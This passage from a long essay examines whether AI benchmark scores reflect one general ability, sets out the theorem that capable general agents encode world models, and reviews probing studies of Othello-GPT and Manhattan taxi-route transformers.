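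This is the most direct sign in the cross-model data that reasoning and tool use can vary separately. However, the second component is only borderline significant when compared with random data, and Epoch AI calls it weak evidence for the contingent view. Many models had no score on many tests, and the analysis filled those gaps using the five most similar models, which tends to strengthen existing patterns. A double dissociation would require a particular Claude model that beat a particular OpenAI model on agentic tasks and lost to it on mathematics, and a component with weights of opposite sign doesn't show this by itself.

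### Has the general component weakened?

If the contingent view is right, the first component should shrink as laboratories begin to specialise. Krakauer looked for this by separately analysing models from different periods, using their scores on MMLU, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming problems.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
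| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The fall from 92% to 64% coincides with the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, and Krakauer suggests that a second dimension appeared then. But the last row is based on only four models. With so few, the correlation between two tests has to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. Krakauer says that the data for this period cannot confirm a second factor.

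A smaller fall has somewhat better support. With graduate-level science questions added as a fifth test, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods, which have seven models each. The models in each period were released within a few months of each other, too little time for their scores to rise much together, so progress over time can't explain either figure. Krakauer interprets the fall as real divergence between laboratories' methods. He also finds a statistically significant change in early 2024, but that analysis adds models one at a time to a growing pool, and he warns that its significance test can't distinguish a gradual trend from a change in structure.

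Saturation could also explain the smaller general component. By late 2024 the best models scored near the maximum on several of these tests, and that alone would shrink the component even if one ability still determined all the scores.

Krakauer also removes the first component from the five test scores. Seven of the ten correlations that remain are negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and he concludes that the skills partly trade off against each other. But removing the first component produces most of that average by itself. If *k* tests correlate equally, removing it leaves correlations of −1/(*k* − 1), which is −0.25 for five tests. A single ability plus noise would therefore give almost the same average.

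The pairs that stay positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). This may reflect a real division between hard reasoning and routine execution. However, Krakauer applied parallel analysis to seven sets of models and tests, and it did not retain a second component in any of them.

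He proposes that the general component changed because models began using tools such as code interpreters for procedural work. If so, that would matter a great deal for how reasoning relates to tool use, but these scores can't show that he is right because the benchmarks were designed for models without tools.

### Four abilities in place of one

A statistical model from September 2026 extends Epoch's index by giving every system four ability scores. It includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, alongside the AI models. It uses several abilities because a single one can't explain why most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse.

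The name of each fitted ability, or axis, reflects the tests that depend on it most. For fluid intelligence, these are ARC-AGI, its successor ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT. For scientific knowledge and reasoning, they are science questions and FrontierMath, and for agentic capability, they are long practical tasks such as freelance work and software repair. The last axis covers older question-answering tests that developers have stopped running on new models. The four-axis version predicts scores left out of the fitting much better than a single index does.

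The best models are above every human group on the scientific axis. On the fluid axis, they are probably above average adults but below experts. The strengths of current models are therefore clearly uneven compared with people's, but this doesn't show that the abilities vary separately from one AI model to another. Language models could differ from people in several ways but from each other in only one.

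The data are also sparse. Scores fill only 6% of the table of test-takers and tests, and the average test-taker has about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced two different sets of axes. The researchers therefore had to add two priors, assumptions built into a model before fitting it to the data. One requires experts to be at least as good as skilled generalists on every ability. The other nudges the estimates for each new release in a family, such as Claude Opus, above those for the previous release.

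With both priors, all ten runs agreed on the axes, though four runs still placed some human groups and older models differently. With three axes instead of four, the runs disagreed again. The second prior assumes that abilities rise from one release to the next, so these results can't be neutral evidence on whether abilities rise together.

How the abilities combine is another assumption, and it matters for agents. In a compensatory model, strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. The chance of success is σ(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ + … − *d*), where each θ is an ability, each *a* is how much the test depends on that ability, *d* is the test's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In a non-compensatory model, a test requires all its abilities at once, so each ability has its own curve, and the chance of success is the product of the resulting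 probabilities.

Suppose that booking a trip depends equally on reasoning and on predicting what the website will do. An agent is 2 units above what the task demands in reasoning and 2 units below in prediction. In the compensatory form, these cancel out and the agent succeeds half the time. In the non-compensatory form, its chance of success is 0.88 × 0.12, or about 10%. The non-compensatory form seems closer to how agents fail, since excellent arithmetic doesn't help much if the agent can't foresee that pressing "Pay" again will buy another ticket.

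The published model is compensatory. The non-compensatory version didn't converge, and a mixture of the two converged only under heavy constraints and predicted less accurately. This is only weak evidence that abilities compensate for one another, because 94% of the table is empty. The results mostly show that the available scores are too sparse to fit the more demanding non-compensatory model.

### Release date and size

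Even unrelated abilities will correlate if researchers pool old models with new ones. For example, two tests might be uncorrelated among models of the same year, but older models average 40 on both and newer ones average 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each group. If the groups are the same size, the difference between them adds 225 to each test's variance and the spread within them adds 100. The pooled correlation is 225/325, or 0.69, which is close to what Ilić and Gignac found.

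Release date explains between 47% and 72% of the variance on each of the five tests in Krakauer's data. When he subtracted a straight-line trend over time, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations were still positive, so the common factor isn't just an effect of pooling models from different years.

Model size has a similar influence. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of parameters, the adjustable weights in a network, correlated at 0.54 with their general factor. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined the effect in 4,395 models on 19 language and logic tasks. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after he subtracted what size predicted, and a few correlations became slightly negative. Kearns argues that the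 dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a stand-in for size.

Kearns also found more than one factor, with parallel analysis suggesting five for the raw scores and six after the correction for size. Haznitrama and colleagues kept one, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. With thousands of models, even a small component can be distinguished from chance, and Kearns's tasks were narrower, so skills specific to a few tasks could more easily form separate factors.

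I wouldn't treat either correction as revealing the true strength of a general ability. A larger network may really have more of that ability, in which case subtracting the effect of size removes part of what we wanted to measure. The corrections can also remove too little. If two laboratories release models of equal size in the same month, but one has spent ten times as much on training data of every kind, its model will lead on all the tests, and neither correction will remove that lead. The remaining correlations, 0.71 in one study and 0.48 in the other, are consistent with a single general ability, but also with developers training every skill at once.

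### The missing competence

These studies provide some evidence about reasoning and tool use but very little about world modelling, because hardly any of their tests require predicting what an action will change. There is no such test in Ilić and Gignac's battery, Krakauer's five benchmarks, or the ten benchmarks in Haznitrama and colleagues' factor analysis. One of Kearns's 19 tasks comes close, since it requires working out who is holding which object after a series of swaps, but the effect of each swap is obvious and the only difficulty is keeping track.

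Haznitrama and colleagues added three tests of their own, adapted from neuropsychology, and ran them on ten models. In one, a model opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to work out from the record of its moves which boxes can still hold one. This measures state representation, since the model never has to predict anything.

Another is Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which the model picks the figure that completes a pattern. Scores on the picture version had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. The puzzles could measure an ability that the general factor misses. But with ten models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7, and several of the models scored no better than guessing.

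Epoch AI's data include Factorio and tests of operating a computer, which score an agent on what it achieves, not on its predictions. VPCT comes closest to testing environment prediction, although it doesn't test whether a model can predict the effects of its own actions. On the second component, VPCT and video understanding both have negative signs, while the agentic tests have positive ones. The component may therefore reflect weaker vision rather than a difference between acting well and predicting well.

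Li and colleagues' next-state scores measure the relevant ability, but they cover too few models for a factor analysis, and the household results depended heavily on the wording of the environment's messages. General capability scores barely test an agent's foresight, so inferring foresight from them is an extrapolation.

### What would tell the readings apart

A better set of tests would settle part of the question. It would need at least two reasoning tests, R₁ and R₂, and two tests of next-state prediction, P₁ and P₂, all given to models of similar age and size. If one ability lies behind all four, the correlation r between any two tests is the product of their loadings on that ability. Then r(R₁, R₂) × r(P₁, P₂) must equal r(R₁, P₁) × r(R₂, P₂), because both sides multiply the same four loadings. Spearman used comparisons of this kind to argue for *g*.

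Suppose the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.8 and so do the two prediction tests. The product of these correlations is 0.64. If each reasoning test also correlates with each prediction test at 0.8, the product of two such correlations is also 0.64, and one ability is enough to explain all the correlations. If the reasoning and prediction tests correlate with each other at only 0.5, the second product is 0.25, and one ability is not enough. The two prediction tests would have to use different formats, since a shared scoring rule such as exact match could raise their correlation by itself. Two tests of tool use could be added in the same way.

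A battery like this can show whether one quantity is enough to describe the scores, but not why. The products would also be equal if developers always bought reasoning data and prediction data in the same proportions. Epoch AI suggests finding an unusual benchmark that no model has seen in training and checking whether scores on it follow general capability. They should in the deep world, while in the contingent world they should scatter or depend on which developers happened to train on something similar.

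As Epoch AI notes, outsiders don't know what a model was trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also attract more attention, so a survey of well-known tests would exaggerate the scatter in scores. Predicting the effects of actions in a newly invented environment seems a good candidate for a test, provided researchers publish the result whether or not the top models fail.

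Researchers can test the two views by changing the training of one model, so they don't have to guess what other developers did. If they train it further on mathematics alone, the deep view predicts that its tool use and next-state prediction should also improve, while the contingent view predicts that only its mathematics should.

Changes in developers' priorities provide a rougher version of the same test. Under the contingent view, later Claude models would lose their distinctive position on the second component if Anthropic put much more of its effort into advanced mathematics. Under the deep view, there was never a trade-off between agentic work and mathematics, and the pattern should fade as more models and tests are added, whether or not Anthropic changes its focus.

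## The argument that a capable agent must contain a world model

Benchmark scores can show that two abilities tend to occur together, but not that one requires the other. Researchers have tried to prove mathematically that acting capably requires the ability to predict, contrary to an older view that a capable agent doesn't need a world model.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is the best-known defender of that view. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) described mobile robots made of parallel parts that each linked perception directly to action, instead of modules that pass descriptions of the world to one another. The robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices. His slogan, as quoted on the website A History of AI, was "The world is its own best model", because the world is always up to date and leaves out no detail. A booking agent in this style would look at the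 page, react to it and look again, without predicting what a button will do.

Many current agents are model-free, meaning that training shapes their policy directly and no separate component learns to predict the environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) argues that such agents must still learn a model of the environment to become general. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, whereas the paper's proof recovers the model from the agent's policy and goals.

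### The environment, the goals and the failure rate

The theorem assumes a controlled Markov process with a finite set of states, at least two actions, and fixed probabilities of moving between states. P_ss′(*a*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. The agent always sees the full state, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.

This last condition excludes some of the cases in which foresight matters most. A live booking site doesn't meet it, because nobody can undo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. A test copy of the site with a reset button could meet the condition.

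A simple goal specifies some states or actions and whether they must occur now, next or eventually. An agent might have to reach the payment page eventually and the confirmation page next. These goals can form a sequence, whose depth, *n*, is the number of sub-goals it contains. A goal can also offer alternatives. In Richens and colleagues' example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

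The agent's policy takes the goal and the history so far and returns one action, with no randomness. Its failure rate δ compares it with the best possible policy. For every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best policy succeeds).

If the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 must achieve it at least 60% of the time. Failing at an impossible goal doesn't count against the agent. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's architecture or training, or about whether its preferences are rational.

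Under these conditions, for any *n* greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

The recovered estimates are a world model in the narrow sense, since they predict the next state from the present state and an action.

### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof gives an algorithm that recovers the probabilities. Suppose that pressing "Refresh" on a simulated booking site's fare page brings up a discount with probability 0.2. A researcher wants to recover this number from an agent but can only set goals and watch which action the agent takes first.

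The researcher sets a goal involving 25 tries. In each try, the agent must go to the fare page, press "Refresh" and see the result. The agent can always return to the fare page, so the number of discounts follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 25 tosses of a biased coin.

The agent can meet the goal in two ways. It can press "Refresh" first and then get at most *k* discounts in the 25 tries, or press "Home" first and then get more than *k*. The first press commits it to one of these alternatives, so it is in effect a bet on how often discounts appear.

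The researcher repeats the question with larger and larger values of *k*. When *k* is 0, the first alternative requires 25 tries without a discount, which has a probability of only 0.4%, so a good agent presses "Home". The chance of at most four discounts is 42%, and of at most five it is 62%. A perfect agent therefore switches to "Refresh" at *k* = 5, and 5/25 gives the correct probability, 0.2. In general, the switch comes at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of tries multiplied by P. The agent doesn't have to play out the tries, because its first action shows which alternative it has chosen. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome produces a model of the whole environment.

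An imperfect agent makes the switching point less precise. With δ = 0.5, it may choose the less likely alternative if that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. At *k* = 4 and *k* = 5 the agent can choose either. At *k* = 3 the alternatives have probabilities of 23% and 77%, so it must press "Home", and at *k* = 6 they have 78% and 22%, so it must press "Refresh". The switch therefore comes at *k* = 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate lies between 0.16 and 0.24.

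Each try consists of two sub-goals, and the opening press adds one more, so 25 tries make a goal of depth 51. This is why the bound contains *n* − 1 and a factor of 2.

The algorithm is the same for every agent and environment and receives no information about the booking site, so the 0.2 must have come from the agent. An older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), is much weaker. Richens and colleagues point out that, under that theorem, a policy would count as a model of its environment even if it took the same action in every state.

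Brooks's approach fails in this example because the agent must place its bet before it has seen the result of a single refresh. All it can observe is that it is on the fare page. If it could first press "Refresh" fifty times and count the discounts, it wouldn't need to know the probability in advance. These goals don't allow that, but many practical tasks let an agent experiment and recover from mistakes. The theorem therefore refutes Brooks only for agents that must commit to a choice before they can observe how their environment behaves.

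### How accurate the model has to be

The table shows the largest error that the bound allows in several cases.

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth *n* | Largest error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0 | 51 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 51 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 51 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 51 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 5,001 | 0.002 |

Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy. If it maintains that rate on goals with 501 sub-goals, its policy must still encode the probability to within 0.10.

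The bound is less useful for rare events. When P is 0.01 and the depth is 51, the permitted error is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An estimate of zero would satisfy the bound, so even an agent with no failures might not have learned that the event can happen. For example, if one payment in a hundred fails without an error message, a user would want a booking agent to know that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it at this depth.

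The bound is zero for outcomes that are certain or impossible, such as those of most website buttons, which do the same thing every time. But the theorem adds little if the whole environment is deterministic. A policy without randomness then achieves a given goal either always or never. Any failure rate below 1 therefore means that the agent achieves every achievable goal up to depth *n*, and such an agent obviously knows what the buttons do.

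### Short-sighted and single-minded agents

Agents that only pursue immediate results don't need a world model. To get a confirmation page on the next step, the booking agent has to know that "Pay" is more likely to produce it than "Back", but not whether "Pay" works 90% of the time or 20%. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices don't limit what any single transition probability could be. They consider an environment in which all actions have the same effects, so every choice is optimal and the agent's choices are compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

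The short-sighted agent has some knowledge, because its choices rank the actions. But calling this ranking a *world model* would overstate what the agent knows, since nobody could use the ranking to simulate a booking.

An agent can also look far ahead but have only one goal. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calculates how much an observer who initially knows nothing about the environment would learn about it from the optimal policy for a single reward. For a very broad class of rewards, the observer learns exactly log₂ *m* bits per state, where *m* is the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full model of the same environment consists of 100 probability distributions, one for each state-action pair, which 46 bits can summarize only crudely.

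The theorem depends on the agent having a variety of goals. Each either-or choice reveals at most one bit, so building up an accurate model takes many different choices. A machine built for one purpose can therefore be optimal while encoding very little about how its environment works, and the theorem does not rule out robots like Brooks's.

Even a complete set of transition probabilities can leave out causal relationships. Suppose that pressing "Pay" reduces the number of free seats and sends an email at the same moment. An agent can predict both without knowing whether one causes the other, but it would need that knowledge if the site's developers later changed how seats are counted. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that agents able to adapt to enough such changes must learn a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge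 than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

### Experiments with agents that break the assumptions

A real agent may do well on most goals and fail completely on a few. Its worst-case failure rate is then 1, and the bound becomes infinite. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, 5 actions, and at most five possible outcomes per action. They let agents explore at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps. Every agent failed completely on some goals, no matter how long it had explored.

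To extract the probabilities, they used simpler bets than those in the proof. In the fare example, the agent might have to choose between betting on a discount on one refresh and betting on *k* refreshes in a row without one. If the chance of a discount is 20% per refresh, the probability of seven in a row without one is 21%, and of eight, 17%. An agent that knows the true chance will therefore switch to betting on the discount when *k* reaches eight.

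Although the theorem guaranteed no level of accuracy here, the extracted probabilities were fairly accurate on average. At a goal depth of 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error for the more experienced agents only slightly, to 0.031.

Most of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 random steps, each of the 100 combinations of state and action comes up 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 trials produces an average error of about 0.03, even without any extraction.

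However, every agent in this experiment was model-based. Each one built a table of probabilities from its exploration and used the table to plan. The results show that the algorithm can recover a model an agent already has, even if the agent's performance is patchy. They don't show that an agent trained without a model has learned one, which is the claim Brooks's supporters would dispute.

### Randomness and hidden states

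*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a booking agent sees web pages rather than the airline's database.

For an agent whose choices involve randomness, the researcher looks at which alternative it chooses more often. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best chance of success, yet the researcher learns nothing from its choices. The guarantee is also weaker. With P = 0.5 and 25 tries, the largest error for an agent with no failures rises from 0.10 to 0.18. When δ = 0.4, it is 0.28.

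The result for hidden states holds even if all states look identical to the agent, which seems too strong. Cifuentes explains that it holds because the goals refer to the true states and have no time limit. An agent that presses buttons at random will eventually press "Refresh" on the fare page 25 times, without knowing it was on that page. It only has to think about the opening bet, and which bet is better still depends on the true probability.

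The result would fail if the goals referred to what the agent observes, because when everything looks the same, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden environment. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also make the result false. Users generally want to get their tickets quickly and see a confirmation, so we can learn little about practical agents from this part of the extension.

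A third extension is more useful. In the original proof, a goal with 25 tries combines 2²⁵ possible sequences of outcomes, about 34 million, and it is hard to imagine training or testing an agent on such goals. Cifuentes proves that simple bets between two alternatives, like those in the experiments, are enough if δ is below one half. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, faster than the 1/√*n* of the original bound.

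### Does any real agent meet the conditions?

The theorem applies to an agent only if someone has shown that the agent is competent over the right family of goals. For each transition, the proof uses about as many goals as there are tries, so the family is much smaller than the set of all possible goals, but it must cover every transition the model is supposed to include. A benchmark such as τ-bench is far from sufficient, because it tests a fixed set of customer requests that weren't designed to isolate individual transitions. A 90% success rate on such tasks doesn't measure δ on the goals in the proof.

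In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose actions depend only on the goal and the present state. They prove that if such an agent is less than optimal, no limit below 1 on its failure rate holds for goals of unlimited depth. Small shortfalls compound, as in the Tower of Hanoi.

This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes the depth *n* in advance. But for an imperfect agent of this kind, δ approaches 1 as *n* grows, so we can't make *n* as large as we like and conclude from the bound that any agent with δ below 1 must have an almost perfect model.

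Lu and colleagues therefore propose to certify one transition at a time. Their bets let the agent choose between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1. The point at which the agent changes its choice confines P to a narrow interval. With 25 tries and no failures, the error is at most about 0.02. However, their algorithm needs the transition's true probability, or a good estimate of it, because it certifies the transition only if that value lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. Low errors on certified transitions therefore result largely from how the algorithm selects them.

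In their more informative maze experiment, the agent planned routes using an incomplete model of a 625-cell maze. When the researchers placed a key and a door at certified transitions, the agent took near-optimal routes to both. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. An agent's world model can evidently be accurate in some parts but not others, and success depends on which parts the task uses. For example, a booking agent could be completely wrong about how the seat map works and still buy tickets reliably for customers who don't choose a seat.

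Broad success would be evidence that an agent has a world model, but a failed task is not evidence that it lacks one, because poor planning and a wrong model can produce the same behaviour. An agent that pays twice might know what the second press will do and still plan badly. Lu and colleagues therefore make no claim about uncertified transitions.

### Encoding a model and using it

The conference version of the paper was titled *General agents need world models*, and a later version replaced "need" with "contain". The later title is more accurate because, as Richens and colleagues state, they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

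An accurate world model can be extracted from a lookup table that never predicts anything. With 20 states, 5 actions and 25 tries, the proof requires the answers to about 50,000 either-or questions. Someone could write all the answers into a table, add directions for getting from each state to every other, and use the result as an agent. The extraction algorithm would recover an accurate model from this agent, which only looks up the row for each question and returns the action written there.

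Whoever filled in the table had to know the probabilities, so knowledge of the environment was necessary at some stage. A neural network might acquire that knowledge in training in the same way, as a large collection of good responses. A reasonable objection is that the number of possible goals grows explosively with depth, so it would be far more efficient for a network to learn the dynamics once and work out each response from them. But this objection is about how networks learn, and the theorem doesn't depend on it or support it.

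The mutual-information researchers express a similar reservation in an informal explainer of their paper. They reason that any information in an agent's actions must come from somewhere inside the agent, but add that they are a long way from showing that it has the structure of a world model.

Even if one can recover a world model from an agent's choices, the agent may be unable to describe it. A language model could always make the right bet on discounts and still give the wrong answer when someone asks how often "Refresh" produces one. Writing a prediction and choosing an action are different tasks, and training may improve one more than the other. The theorem is therefore compatible with Li and colleagues' household results, in which GPT-5 completed tasks far more reliably than it predicted the environment's messages. The household tasks are also too narrow a family to satisfy the theorem's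 conditions.

The same distinction matters for the hypothetical agent that books trips reliably on many sites but can't predict what its actions do. The theorem allows such an agent if "can't predict" means that it gives wrong answers to questions about the next page. It rules out only an agent that succeeds over the required family of goals while its choices carry no accurate information about the environment. A failed prediction test therefore can't contradict the theorem, though extracted models may still help check what an agent knows.

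An agent uses its model if the model causally affects its choices. To test this, researchers can look for the part of the network that seems to encode the discount probability, change the encoded value from 0.2 to 0.6, and see whether the agent starts betting on more discounts. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of evidence can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such a change already assumes that it has a causal world model. It seems researchers can avoid this problem by measuring how the agent responds instead of assuming it. The lookup table would fail this test, because no single entry in it stores the discount probability.

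## The view that language models reason without a sound world model

Nobody has shown that today's language models meet the conditions of the necessity theorem, so the theorem leaves open whether they contain an accurate model of their environment. Several well-known researchers think they don't. In their view, a language model can produce good answers and even good plans from patterns in text, without reliably tracking a situation or predicting how an action will change it.

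### What the critics claim

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks an AI system needs a separate component for predicting the world. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026) summarises the design he proposed in 2022. The component fills in missing information about the present state and predicts which states could follow from an imagined sequence of actions. LeCun would train it with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of what comes next instead of every pixel. This lets it ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. He objects that language models work with text, while the physical world is continuous and far richer. This objection applies more directly to a robot than to a software agent that makes bookings, whose whole environment is text and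 buttons.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that language models have no stable model of the world that they update as events unfold. A booking agent with such a model would record once that the ticket is in the basket, then consult and update that record at every later step. Without one, the agent might describe the basket correctly in one sentence and contradict itself in the next. Marcus's objection is as much about how language models represent the current state of the world as about how they predict. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) cites his 2020 argument that developers should explicitly build elements of human cognitive models into AI systems.

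Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, argues that language models write plausible plans with no guarantee that the plans will work. A plan is valid only if each action is possible in the state that the earlier actions produce, and checking this requires a model of what every action does. He recommends pairing the language model with a separate program that checks its plans and sends back any faults. A high success rate doesn't refute his argument, because a planner that is right 99% of the time still offers no guarantee. It would count against LeCun's and Marcus's views only if the tasks couldn't be solved without an accurate world model.

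### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence against the critics comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip their opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned to continue lists of moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet its moves were nearly always legal. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the moves stayed legal on unfamiliar branches of the game tree, so the network wasn't just repeating games from its training data.

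The researchers then trained a probe, a second, much smaller network that predicts a given fact from the first network's activations. It recovered the contents of the board with high accuracy, but a simpler linear probe did poorly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network encodes each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. A linear probe can read that encoding easily. They could also control the network's moves by editing the encoded board, so the network uses this information to choose moves.

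The encoded board is a state representation. To keep it correct, the network has to work out which discs flip after every move, and Nanda and colleagues could read these flips from the activations too. Computing the new board from the old board and a move is the core of next-state prediction, but the network does this for moves that are already on the list. Its training rewarded legal moves regardless of their quality, so it had no need to look ahead and compare the boards that different moves would produce.

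In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They found that all seven learned similar features of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one unusual network, although all seven were trained on Othello.

### Good routes from a bad map

A model's legal moves can be weak evidence that it has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that continues until the grid is full. On a grid with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random and encodes nothing about the board makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

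They looked for the same problem in models trained on routes through Manhattan, whose streets they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. They used the start and end points of real taxi rides to generate routes, and wrote each route as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes for a map with slightly altered distances, and on random walks. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places.

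Their main test, sequence compression, takes two different routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both, since the taxi is in the same position. A second test, sequence distinction, checks whether the model distinguishes positions that allow different continuations. The last column of the table shows how many routes were valid when the researchers replaced 10% of the model's turns, each time with the legal turn the model ranked lowest. All figures are percentages.

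| Training routes | Legal next turn | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shortest | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| Altered shortest | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 | 4 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

When the researchers overrode only 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 66%, although the first two columns would suggest that all three models had learned Manhattan's street map. The model's training routes averaged about 40 turns, so roughly a third of the test routes would have included at least one detour. A single detour apparently almost always made the route invalid.

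Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. That map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors weren't just occasional random mistakes.

The shortest-path model is the clearest example of what the critics describe, a good policy without a sound world model. It doesn't contradict the necessity theorem, because the theorem applies only to agents that can achieve a much wider range of goals than finding undisturbed shortest routes.

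### What went wrong inside the taxi model

In the random-walk model, by contrast, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the activations at least 90% of the time. To move the taxi inside the network, they also replaced the code for its current intersection with the code for another one next to the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next turn was the right one from the new position. When they inserted the code for a random intersection instead, this happened in 8% of cases.

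Another test is directly relevant to next-state prediction. A linear probe given the network's state and a legal move identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time, counting only intersections it hadn't seen in training. This network therefore has a fairly good world model by the narrow definition.

The model's failures came mostly from losing track of its position. The network stores over 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activation space, so their codes overlap. After many moves, with the destination still far away, the code for the true position weakens and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The model then makes a move that would be legal at that other intersection. This is often harmless, because intersections with the same exits have similar codes. But situations with many moves made and the destination still far away were only 0.1% of the model's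 training, compared with 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of the correct position, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harsh detour test, the share of successful routes rose from 63% to 72%. A weak representation of position therefore explains part of the failure, but more than a quarter of the detour routes still failed.

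The compression score also partly measures how difficult the remaining journey is. In 94 pairs of routes that failed the test, the network had encoded the correct shared intersection for both routes. Moving the destination further away, without changing the routes so far, lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17.

The random-walk model had a good world model but an unreliable state representation, which is a problem for anyone who relies on its routes. This result fits Marcus's complaint about stability quite well. It fits LeCun's complaint less well, because an ordinary transformer learned how moves lead from one intersection to another just by predicting the next token.

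The reply doesn't hold for the model trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% of its intersections, and their probe found the next intersection only 24% of the time. (The 91% in the table comes from a different probe and counts points along routes, so busy intersections weigh more.) The model did internally represent the direction of the destination. This and some knowledge of usual turns seem to be enough for good routes, as long as nothing unexpected happens.

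The design of the network also matters. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while widening each layer hardly helped. They also trained networks to predict their own next internal state in addition to the next token, which resembles LeCun's recommendation. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of equal size, the extra objective raised the share of next intersections that a probe could find from 82% to 95%, so LeCun may be right that this kind of prediction produces better maps. The routes became only slightly more reliable, with success on detours rising from 77.5% to 78.5%.

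### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A model can also predict the next state almost perfectly and still fail to apply what it has learned to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares this to astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also answered many other questions.

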